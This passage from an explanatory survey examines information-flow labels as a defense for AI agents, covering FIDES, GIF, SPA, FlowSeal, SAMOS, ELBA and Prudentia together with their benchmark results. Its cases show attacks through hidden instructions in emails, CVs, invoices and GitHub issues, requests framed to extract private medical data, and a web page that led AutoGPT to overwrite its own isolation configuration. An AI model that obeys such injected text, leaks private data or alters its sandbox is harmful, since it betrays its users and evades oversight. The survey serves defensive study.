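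From step 4 on, the assistant can't send Marco anything, not even the room number it gave him at step 3. Reading public or harmless text afterward doesn't lift this restriction, because intersecting reader sets never adds a reader.

The integrity label can stop the assistant earlier. If Alex's company lets the assistant send mail only from a trusted context, the assistant can't send the reply at step 3, because reading Marco's question has already made its context untrusted.

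### Hiding the results that would tighten the label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps data with restrictive labels out of the model's context. Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. A tool can label its whole result or each field separately, so an email's date can be labeled trusted and its text untrusted.

Before adding a result to the context, FIDES compares the result's label with the context's. If the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the result itself. This refines Willison's two-model pattern by letting the planning model read results that don't tighten the label.

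The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a tool call, and FIDES inserts the contents just before the call runs. It can also pass the variable to a quarantined model. For Marco's first message, the steps might look like this:

```
read_emails()                               # stores #priya and #marco
query_llm("Write an answer", input=#marco)  # stores #reply
send_email(recipient="Marco", body=#reply)
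```

The planning model has read neither message, so its context is still trusted and public. The reply has the readers {Alex, Marco}. An ordinary program then checks the call against two kinds of policy:

- **Integrity:** The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. A stricter version also requires some or all of the arguments to be trusted.
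- **Confidentiality:** Everyone who would receive an argument must be among its permitted readers.

FIDES allows the email to Marco if the integrity policy permits untrusted text in the body. If the planning model had given the quarantined model both messages, only Alex would be permitted to read the reply, and FIDES would block the email. It would then report the violation to the planning model, so the agent could try again with Marco's message alone. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES does this within the ordinary agent loop.

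A company could enforce only the integrity policy. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification and suggest treating any release to someone outside the reader set as intentional, because no untrusted text influenced the decision. This would stop Marco's hidden line from causing a release, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from disclosing the figures by mistake.

### Letting one bit through

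Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from the hidden data. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The model can't choose the next step without knowing whether there was a request, but reading the emails would expose it to any instructions in them.

FIDES lets the planning model send the quarantined model a question whose answer must take a fixed form, such as yes or no. *Constrained decoding* enforces the form by preventing the quarantined model from generating anything else. The planning model reads the answer. If it is "yes", the planning model has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

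The answer is still untrusted, so the label also records its type. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer as a basis for creating an event but reject untrusted free text. Marco can still make the assistant create an event by asking for a meeting, but this is what Alex wanted.

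However, the type label doesn't show how many answers a context contains. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so a context with twenty such answers has the same label as a context with one. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to reveal a sales figure. A policy based on the agent's whole history could limit the number of questions, and Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily support such policies.

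### What FIDES guarantees

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if any sequence of operations the agent has actually performed were run on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results would look the same to an outsider.

The definition does not cover which operations the agent chose. Suppose the assistant uses a tool that takes no arguments to look up exchange rates, but only in quarters when sales rose. The request contains nothing from Priya's message, but someone who sees it arrive learns that sales rose. This is an implicit flow, like the choice between two harmless replies to Marco.

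Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. It would in effect forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that might have read a secret, so an assistant that had opened an inbox could do little else. They settle for a weaker guarantee and point out that TaintDroid made the same compromise.

The integrity check covers more, because it applies to the decision to make a call as well as the call's arguments. Text hidden in a variable can't add a consequential call to the agent's actions. But this check also falls short of noninterference, because an instruction in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the assistant would send it unless the policy also required trusted arguments.

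### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They treated a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks, no attack succeeded on either. The benchmark's own program still reported a few successes, but these were either attacks that the policy had blocked or actions that it allowed.

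FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same checks is therefore that it completes more tasks. The table shows the percentage completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

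On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the unprotected agent. FIDES did not outperform the ordinary agent with checks on travel tasks. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables.

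A stronger model reduced this second problem. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. With the policy checks off, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent using the same model, so handling variables reduces performance less as models improve.

A better model can't remove the conflicts between tasks and policies. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids. In over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks.

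Some tasks succeeded for the wrong reason. In one, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, which would have shown whether any were suspicious. The model therefore judged by the trusted amounts alone, found a large one and changed the password, which broke no policy.

These tests provide little evidence about protecting Priya's figures. FIDES created variables for untrusted data but not for confidential data, and the tests left out constrained decoding. The policies still blocked forbidden disclosures, but the tests didn't measure how many tasks FIDES would complete if it also had to hide every private message.

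### Which messages did the answer need?

Hiding data works when the planning model doesn't need it. When a model has to read many sources together, a system can instead try to determine which sources influenced the output and apply only their labels to it.

Siddiqui and colleagues, some of whom later worked on FIDES, proposed such a method in 2024. It starts with the model's answer y to a prompt x, using a set of documents C. For each less restrictive label L′, it keeps only the documents that L′ allows, written C|L′, and tests whether the answer would still be about as likely:

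U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ

U is a score that is higher when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, and λ is the largest acceptable drop in U. The method looks for the least restrictive label that keeps the drop within λ. It then discards the original answer and has the model write a new one from the remaining documents.

Suppose the assistant has read both messages and drafted "Thursday works" as its reply to Marco. The system tries the label {Alex, Marco}, which excludes Priya's message. If the model assigns the draft about the same probability without that message, it writes the reply again from Marco's message alone, and the assistant can send the new version. If the draft instead quoted the sales figures, it would be far less likely without Priya's message, so the restrictive label would stay.

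The time needed to test every subset of the documents grows exponentially with their number, so the method tests only one subset per possible label. In the experiments with agents, it found a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85 percent of cases. Across all three datasets, it found exactly the right label at least 75 percent of the time.

Rewriting the answer makes an error in the influence test fairly harmless. If the test wrongly discards Priya's message, the reply may be worse, but it can't contain figures that the model no longer has. A small implicit flow remains, because the system used Priya's message to decide whether to discard it. If Marco receives a reply, he learns that her message made little difference to it.

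RTBAS (Zhong et al., 2025) applied this idea to tool calls. Before a call runs, it estimates which earlier parts of the conversation the call depends on, either by asking a language model or by examining how much attention the acting model gave to each part. The policy check then uses only the labels of the relevant parts.

### Measuring influence in bits

Attention is a questionable measure of influence because a model can give weight to a token that doesn't affect its output. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) instead measures the effect on the output. It makes a small change to part of the input and calculates how much the model's next token would reveal about that change.

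A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. GIF takes a stretch of text, such as one sentence in Marco's message, and considers adding small random noise U to its embeddings. If Y is the next token, the influence of the sentence is the *mutual information*

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U),

where H measures uncertainty. The result is zero if knowing the noise would not help anyone predict the token. It is large if small changes to the sentence strongly affect what the model writes next.

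Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the given input with a much simpler system. Let M be a matrix that records how far a small nudge in each direction moves the probabilities of the next token. They prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ),

where τ is the variance of the noise, the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise approaches zero. A computer has checked the proof. In practice, they estimate a simpler upper bound, half of τ times the sum of M's diagonal entries, because this requires only a few passes through the model.

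In one example, a developer told an agent that screens job applicants to recommend only people with five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years hid an instruction in their CV telling the agent to recommend them anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent did so. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the developer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

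In another case, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that included a neighbor's name but not the neighbor's address. GIF assigned the address no influence, while an attention-based measure assigned it 9 percent.

### From a ranking to a decision

Marco's question should influence the reply to him, so a high score doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Štorek and colleagues therefore tested two ways of turning the scores into a decision.

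The simpler method uses a threshold and blocks an action if too many of the most influential tokens come from a forbidden source. In the tests, the method relied on benchmark labels that mark exactly which tokens are injected or private. A deployed system would have only a single "untrusted" label for Marco's whole message.

Štorek and colleagues measured how well the scores separated runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They used six openly available models and their own reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method. These are the averages when the system considered the 50 most influential tokens:

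| Benchmark | What it tests | GIF | RTBAS's attention method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Leaks of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF did better on all three, but it recognized leaks much less reliably than injections. A system that protects Priya's figures would depend on recognizing leaks.

The second way is to give a language model the one to three most influential passages, the user's task and the proposed action, and have it allow or refuse the action. This performed between 3 percent worse and 22 percent better than having the same model read the whole record of the agent's work. On AgentDojo and MSB, the model used about a third as many tokens when it saw a single passage. With three passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on these two benchmarks at less than one eightieth of the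 cost.

### What an estimate does to the guarantee

When a system joins every label in the context, an attacker gains nothing by making text look unimportant. If the system instead estimates how much influence each piece of text has, an attacker can try to make that estimate too low. The attacks in these benchmarks were not written to fool GIF, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attack designed to do so.

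GIF's theorem doesn't close this gap because it covers only very small changes to the input, while noninterference is about replacing or deleting an entire message. Suppose the assistant writes "Speak soon!" to Marco when sales rise and a more formal reply when they fall. Replacing "rose" with "fell" would change the reply, but a very small change to the input for "rose" might not, so GIF could measure almost no influence.

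The theorem also applies to the model that GIF analyzes, which may not be the model that acts. Štorek and colleagues found that a small model could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy. This makes GIF usable with models whose internal workings are secret, but the result is experimental, not part of the proof. If another language model then makes the final decision, an attacker can also try to persuade that model, since it reads passages that include the attacker's text.

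These estimates are more useful where a mistake does limited damage, such as when deciding which emails Alex should review. If the system uses them to remove labels automatically, a rule that was always enforced is again only probably enforced.

### Monday's invoice on Tuesday

Labels also have to persist between requests. If the assistant saves notes on Priya's figures and starts a new session with a fresh label, it could read the notes the next day and send them to Marco.

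In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put their own account number and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The instruction could change the agent's plan, and even if the plan is correct, the money could go to the attacker's account.

SPA plans each request in full before running any tool, as CaMeL does. After a plan finishes, SPA stores each result's value and labels, along with a description of what kind of data it contains and why the agent obtained it. The planning model wrote this description before any tool ran, so the invoice can't have influenced it. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description. It can write a step that retrieves the invoice, and SPA then restores the original labels along with the value.

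SPA checks every plan before the plan runs, applying the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules with separate labels for confidentiality and integrity. The check also covers implicit flows, which FIDES leaves out. Like Jif's compiler, SPA would reject a plan that used Priya's figures to choose between two harmless replies to Marco. The check can find every dependency without running the plan because the planning language has only six kinds of step and allows no calculations inside arguments.

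Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With the label checks on, 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded on these tasks and none succeeded on the original benchmark. SPA hides stored values from the planner, but it still retrieved earlier results 89.9 percent of the time when a later request needed them and they were available.

The label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the extended version. The main cause was the integrity rule, which rejects any plan that passes outside data to a tool requiring trusted input. The policy that would stop SPA from paying the attacker's invoice would also stop it from paying a genuine one, because both account numbers came from outside.

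### A shared page with a blank to fill in

Curious people like Marco can also get private data without hidden instructions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) study an agent that holds someone's private information and deals with a person who wants it but can only send ordinary requests. In their example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, tries to get it.

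They developed three kinds of request:

- **Collaborative work:** Emily creates a shared page about Mark with a section for Jane's notes. The agent sees a document to complete, not a request for information, and fills in what it knows.
- **Disclosure by omission:** Emily lists true and invented facts and asks the agent to clean up the page. The entries it refuses to delete show which facts are true.
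- **Separate channels:** Emily makes the request in one place and receives the information in another, so the agent doesn't connect the two.

The agent that received these requests had detailed instructions to verify who was asking and wait for the owner's consent. An automated search had produced the instructions by testing them against simulated attacks. Those earlier attacks obtained 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the protected items, while the new requests obtained 43.8 to 75.6 percent. The consent procedure started only when the model recognized a request for information, so an attacker could avoid it by presenting the request as something else.

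FlowSeal, the defense Shim and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on the agent recognizing such a request. It labels protected records with their owners, based on where the data came from. Every call that writes or shares something then passes through a check outside the agent's context. Ordinary code determines where the data is going and which labels apply. When a release requires a judgement about meaning, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records without seeing the conversation, so Emily's friendly explanation of the shared page can't influence it directly.

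In tests with eight attacks, FlowSeal cut leaks to 0–3.3 percent of protected items. For the collaborative request, the rate fell from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. On a live agent connected to Gmail and the document service Notion, disclosure by omission fell to zero, from 34.7 percent under an earlier defense. The agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, versus 75.9 percent with the best of the other defenses.

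This is a much smaller loss than SPA's, but FlowSeal addresses a narrower problem. It protects only confidentiality, and Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection. They prove that protected data can't flow to a less protected destination without an authorized release. But FlowSeal uses a language model to check whether the output reveals a record, and this check could miss a paraphrase or a hint, so the proof doesn't rule out every leak.

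### Labels, guarantees and completed tasks

The results in the last column of this table can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different models, tasks and baselines. The guarantees assume that the original labels are correct.

| System | What it labels | What it guarantees | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Tool results, variables and the context | No forbidden explicit flow of secrets, and no consequential action decided in an untrusted context | From 84 to 50 percent with GPT-4o, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments |
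| Permissive propagation | Each document in the context | The model writes the final answer only from documents that its label allows | No loss in answer quality, according to Siddiqui and colleagues |
| GIF | Each input token | A bound on the influence of very small changes, but none on wrong decisions | Not measured |
| SPA | Every value in a plan and every stored result | No plan runs if its data or its conditions break a tool's policy | From 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo |
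| FlowSeal | Protected records, by owner | Every write or share passes a check, which partly relies on a model | 72.4 percent, against 75.9 for the best other defense |

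## Which of the old obstacles return when these models are applied to agents?

All of these guarantees depend on someone supplying labels and policies. That work helped keep people from using multilevel systems and Jif, as did the need for exceptions and for other software to take part. With agents, different people do some of this work, and some of the labels and policies already exist in another form.

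### Access lists that can serve as labels

Programmers who used Jif wrote labels by hand, but much of what an agent reads already comes with a record of who may see it. An email has recipients, a shared document has a list of readers, and a code repository is either public or private. Software can turn these records into labels without asking anyone.

GitHub's server for agents can now label the data it returns. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools. Microsoft worked with GitHub to put the labels in `_meta`, a field in MCP messages for additional information. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and anything from a private repository as private and trusted. Users turn the labels on by adding a line to the server's configuration, and agents that don't understand labels can ignore the field.

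These labels are enough to stop the attack in which a planted issue made an agent publish its user's salary. Once the agent has read the public issue and a private file, its context is both untrusted and private, and a policy forbids it to post publicly from such a context. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish its task without interruption.

Microsoft's format can also label parts of a message separately. In one example, an agent asks to post a sentence in a Teams channel. The request as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, but the sentence is labeled trusted and readable by only two named people. Any part without its own label takes one from the parts around it, so a server has to label only the parts that differ.

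Access lists are imperfect labels because they record who received something, not who is allowed to know it. If Priya wrote to Alex alone about a lunch reservation, the label would block Marco from learning the time of the lunch as strictly as the sales figures. GitHub's integrity rule can be too permissive. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an issue in a private repository, the server labels the complaint trusted, including any instructions hidden in it.

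### Tools that return no labels

Microsoft released an open-source gateway for servers that don't supply labels. The gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. Someone has to prepare each tool by describing the structure of its results, writing a Python function that determines their labels, and choosing or writing a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own servers for workplace mail and chat. This work resembles writing Jif's library signatures. One description serves every agent that uses the tool, but a mistake in it mislabels data for all of them.

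Rougher labels take less effort. MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it connects to the outside world. Microsoft suggests deriving labels from these hints, so that results from the outside world are untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login are private. But each server writes its own hints, and a malicious server could claim that a tool that uploads files only reads them. The MCP project says agents must treat hints as untrusted by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations to the protocol was still a draft in March 2026.

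*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that labels whole tools instead of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. Each label is either high or low. A gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the agent's whole session and updates it after every call.

The scheme has no single mark that fits GitHub's tool for fetching files, because the tool can open any repository the user can. Ntousakis considers two remedies. The tool could report how confidential each repository is, which is close to what GitHub's server now does. Or developers could split it into one tool for public files and another for private files, but the agent would then have to determine which kind of repository it was dealing with before choosing a tool.

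SAMOS stops the GitHub attack earlier than Microsoft's policy does. Once the agent has read the public issue, the SAMOS gateway blocks it from opening a private file, whereas Microsoft's policy lets it read the file and then blocks the public post. SAMOS would therefore block an agent that reads a public bug report and then tries to fix the same bug in a private repository, even if nothing private became public. Ntousakis tested the system only on this attack and calls manual annotation its main limitation.

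The harm a forgotten label can do depends on how the system treats unlabeled data. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces a module for building agents with labels. The module treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the mail tool's results, Priya's figures would enter the context as public, and the assistant could send them to anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default would require the opposite choice. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled data should count as untrusted. That default would be safer but would block more tasks until someone had labeled every tool.

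Labeling is therefore easier than it was in Jif, at least for data that already has an access list. For other data, a person still has to write the labels or the code that produces them.

### One loop instead of every program

An email client written in Jif could not protect a message after another program had opened it. An agent calls its tools through a single loop, so a company that controls the loop can check calls to many programs without rewriting them.

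GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental version of this behind a setting called `FIDES_IFC`. The agent keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after each result and attaches it to each request. It enforces policies for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server, but Microsoft says it doesn't yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers. Using a single label for the whole context also brings back label creep, as in Alex's inbox.

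Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has included an experimental module based on FIDES since version 1.3.0. The module checks the policy before each tool call, processes the labels on the result, and by default hides untrusted results in variables. Microsoft demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains instructions to open `.env`, a file that often holds secret keys, and to post its contents as a public comment. If the model follows them and opens the file, the file's private label applies to the whole context. The commenting tool accepts only public content, so the module blocks the comment or asks the user about it.

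The module has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. These are simpler than sets of readers, but they can't distinguish a message Priya may read from one Marco may read. To limit label creep, Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages and labels that weaken when the application shortens the conversation's history.

These features show few signs of leaving the experimental stage. Microsoft's documentation still marks the module as experimental. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the reference page for the label code in GitHub's server, says that the code only defines the labels and that a separate service enforces them. The page also says that the latest version of GitHub's software no longer contains this package, though GitHub may have moved the code rather than dropped the labels.

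GitHub (2026) announced that MCP would remove sessions on July 28, 2026, to make servers easier to scale. SAMOS starts a new level whenever an agent connects and tracks it for the length of the session, so a gateway designed that way would probably need another way to recognize which calls belong to the same run. Copilot CLI should be less affected, because the agent keeps the label and sends it with each request.

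Labels can still get lost when data leaves the loop. If Alex's assistant saves a summary of both messages as a file, the file's sharing settings can limit who reads it, but ordinary file permissions don't record that part of the text came from a stranger. Another agent that opens the file might treat all of it as trusted. A shell causes a similar problem inside the loop, because one command can read many files and contact several servers. Microsoft also intends its method for shell commands, but its prototypes focus on MCP tools.

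A company can now get some protection by changing only its own agent, which was rarely possible with Jif or HiStar. Full protection still requires changes to the servers, the shell and other agents.

### A model that writes the typed program

Converting a poker game to Jif took a programmer 150 hours. In ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, the model does most of this kind of work by writing the Haskell programs. The developer provides a library of permitted operations. If a program fails the type check, ELBA sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.

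One ELBA example is an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type for trusted entries, and the only function that can create one fetches it from DBLP. The function that saves entries accepts only this type. The model can sort, filter and combine entries freely, but a program that tries to save an invented entry fails type checking. In a test on 100 topics, ELBA produced no false citations among 925. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations.

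The models had little trouble writing well-typed programs. In tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they averaged 0.1 retries per program that ELBA requested, and retries took 3.4 percent of the running time. In 0.26 percent of runs, a model never produced a program that passed. The comparison with Jif is loose, because these programs are much shorter than a poker game. LIO, the information-flow library that ELBA uses, also checks labels while a program runs, so the model doesn't have to annotate every variable.

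Policies still conflicted with tasks after the annotation work was removed. The table shows how many of the 21 Slack tasks each system completed when there was no attack. The ranges cover four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| System | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 14–18 | 8–10 |
| CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 |

With so few tasks, chance could explain some of ELBA's lead. The lead was clearer in a larger set of 105 cases with injected text, where ELBA, with its policies on, completed 40 to 52 and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. But ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again whenever the agent has to react to new data.

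None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against either system, even without policies, so the test provided little evidence about security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated models that always follow injected instructions, by changing ELBA so that any part of the agent that read such an instruction received it as its task. Between 16 and 42 percent of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

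ELBA's guarantee covers a whole application only if developers write all of it in Haskell. AgentDojo is written in Python, so the researchers had to connect it to ELBA for their tests. Many companies would be reluctant to rewrite their agents in another language. A person also still has to write the library and its types. If the saving function took ordinary text by mistake, the type checker would accept invented entries, just as Jif accepted a leak because of an incorrect library signature.

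### Rules for tasks that nobody planned

Google could write one SELinux policy for millions of phones because the phones' system programs do the same things every day. Similarly, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that an app generally performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and present them to the user at installation. An agent's user, however, describes a task in ordinary language, often leaves parts of it open and may change it during the conversation. The agent can also combine tools in new ways and visit any web address, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.

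Suppose Alex tells the assistant, "Help Marco prepare for the meeting, but keep the numbers to yourself until Friday." A formal policy has to define which numbers Alex means, whether a chart without figures counts, and when on Friday the restriction ends. If Marco then asks for the agenda, which mentions a revenue forecast, the policy must allow or refuse the request even though Alex never said whether the agenda could be shared.

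A language model could translate Alex's instruction into formal rules. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, systems that do this usually accept the translation without validating it. Ordinary code then enforces the rules exactly, even if they are wrong. Ideally, the rules would permit the same actions as the instruction in every situation the agent could reach. No program can verify this with certainty because the instruction is ambiguous, so any automatic check is only probably correct.

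The paper proposes making the comparison more reliable by restricting how people phrase instructions and what form the rules can take. The system would also need definitions of words such as "sensitive", which users rarely explain, and a limit on how far the rules may depart from the instruction. All of these are open research problems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers and reached a similar view of formal verification for agents. One system it describes, VeriSafe Agent, turns a user's intention into formal rules and checks each on-screen action against them before it happens. But if the rules misstate the intention, a wrong action can pass the check.

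Many leaks can be prevented without rules written for a particular task. Kolluri and colleagues consider FIDES's integrity and confidentiality policies sufficient for most practical situations, and require tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two.

Microsoft gives an example policy of this kind for posting in a Teams channel:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, get the list of channel members and remove everyone who may already read the text. If nobody is left, allow the post.
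3. If somebody is left, ask the user, naming the accounts that would gain access.

The policy works for any user and any task because it depends on the channel's membership list and the text's label. A vendor can write it once, as Google does for Android, so customers don't have to write anything. MCP servers can send agents such policies in the same field that carries labels.

Someone still has to decide whether the policy is right. Step 1 lets an agent in a trusted context post to anyone, so it wouldn't stop Alex's assistant from disclosing the figures by mistake. A company worried about such mistakes could delete step 1, but it would then have to approve many posts that its employees had intended.

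For agents, general rules about who may receive data are easier to write and share than the policies Jif's programmers needed. But rules that fit one user's task are harder to write than rules for a phone app, and no one yet has a reliable way to generate them.

### Fewer approval requests

Officers who tested the military's multilevel email system had to press keys to approve transfers they didn't understand. Many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, so labels can reduce the number of requests rather than add to it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this benefit. Those studies required protected agents to work without any approvals and compared them with unprotected agents that could do anything, as if a person had approved every action.

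They measured two other quantities on AgentDojo. One was the number of approvals an agent needed across all the tasks it completed, and the other was the share of tasks it completed without any. They also built an agent called Prudentia, which uses FIDES's labels and knows what the policies are. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
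|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The first two agents complete the same tasks in the same way, so the labels alone removed a third of the approval requests. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia reduced approvals by more relative to FIDES. It needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent, compared with 75.7 percent).

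In FIDES, the model learns what a policy forbids when the policy blocks a call. Prudentia's tool descriptions state the policies in advance, and the model also sees the label of its own context. Before reading a hidden variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterward. This discourages it from reading an untrusted email when it could pass the email to a quarantined model. These changes are all instructions to the model, and the code that enforces the policies is unchanged. If the model plans badly, it causes more requests or fails the task, but it can't bypass a check.

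Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. Suppose someone emails Alex a list of ten chores, each requiring a consequential action. Reading the list makes the context untrusted, so the assistant would normally need ten approvals. If Alex endorses the email first, the assistant treats it as trusted and can do all ten without asking again. But endorsing the email is riskier than approving each action. If the sender hid an eleventh instruction in it, Alex would have to notice it while reading, whereas with individual approvals Alex would see it as a separate action when asked to approve it.

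Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for confidentiality. Whether the assistant may disclose something usually depends on the recipient and the occasion, so they think the user should approve each disclosure separately. Labels therefore spare Alex more questions about untrusted mail than about sharing Priya's figures.

WASP is a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Prudentia needed no approvals on it, and no attack succeeded. An ordinary agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task, and injected text diverted it in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the website. However, the tasks only involved upvoting a post or commenting on it, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text. An agent handling Alex's inbox would have to read much more.

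These experiments had no human participants. The researchers counted calls that failed a label check and assumed that a user would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks. The results show how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide. People may pay more attention to three requests than to thirty, but nobody tested this. Kolluri and colleagues point out that labels can replace approvals only as a defense against attacks. If the model misunderstands Alex and deletes the wrong file in a trusted context, every label check still passes.

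Users also need to understand the requests they do get. Labels could help by showing where untrusted text came from or who would gain access to something. In Microsoft's example policy, though, the message identifies those people by account ID, so the agent would have to translate the IDs into names. The Agent Framework module names the blocked tool and the label responsible, and Microsoft describes the module's approvals as coarse. A user who doesn't know what a "private context" is would be in much the same position as the officers with their function keys.

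### Who gains from the extra work?

Flume made a website noticeably slower, but an agent already waits for a language model before each tool call, and comparing two labels takes far less time. The delay from checking labels should therefore rarely be a reason to avoid them.

The methods that make labels usable require more computation. Hiding a message from the main model means running a second model to read it, although the main model then has less text to process. Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods that hide data in variables or run a model several times are too slow for some agents that must respond quickly.

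Companies also have a new reason to pay for this kind of security. Multilevel operating systems gave customers more restrictions and an assurance that was hard to see, whereas labels may let an agent interrupt its user less often, which is much of an agent's value. Microsoft also suggests that businesses can use the module's record of labels and decisions to show that they comply with regulations.

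But users can reduce interruptions more easily by turning approvals off or letting a second model review actions, as Claude Code does, and neither requires labels. A company would prefer labels only if it cared about their stronger guarantee, and as with the Orange Book's upper classes, it is unclear how many do.

Agents in use show little sign of that preference. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, three for programming (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three for using the web (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). The counts include partial protection.

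| Defense | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the agent's actions and output | 3 | 3 |
| Activity logs | 3 | 3 |
| Human approval | 3 | 0 |
| Filters on incoming text | 0 | 3 |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 0 | 3 |
| Privilege separation | 1 | 1 |
| Access control | 1 | 0 |
| Information-flow control | 0 | 0 |
| Formal verification | 0 | 0 |
| Separate identities for agents | 0 | 0 |

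Six agents are a small sample, and the versions predate Microsoft's 2026 releases. But the web agents constantly read text from strangers, often while logged in to the user's accounts, and had neither labels nor human approval.

The history of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, suggests one reason developers patch individual flaws instead of adding information-flow control. Kim and colleagues studied five of AutoGPT's security flaws and list information-flow control as a missing defense for three of them. In one of the five, instructions on a web page could make the agent overwrite the file that configured its own isolation. The developers made the file read-only, which protected it, but the agent still followed instructions from web pages. Each repair was small and solved the problem just reported, while adding information-flow labels would have meant changing the whole agent. Customers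 of the 1970s penetration testers often chose quick patches for the same reason.

The company that adds labels also does not always benefit from them. If a mail provider labeled its messages, the labels would protect people using other companies' agents. GitHub added labels to both its server and its coding agent, but Microsoft owns GitHub, so one company could weigh the work on both against the benefit. A mail provider that sells no agent would have less reason to add labels.
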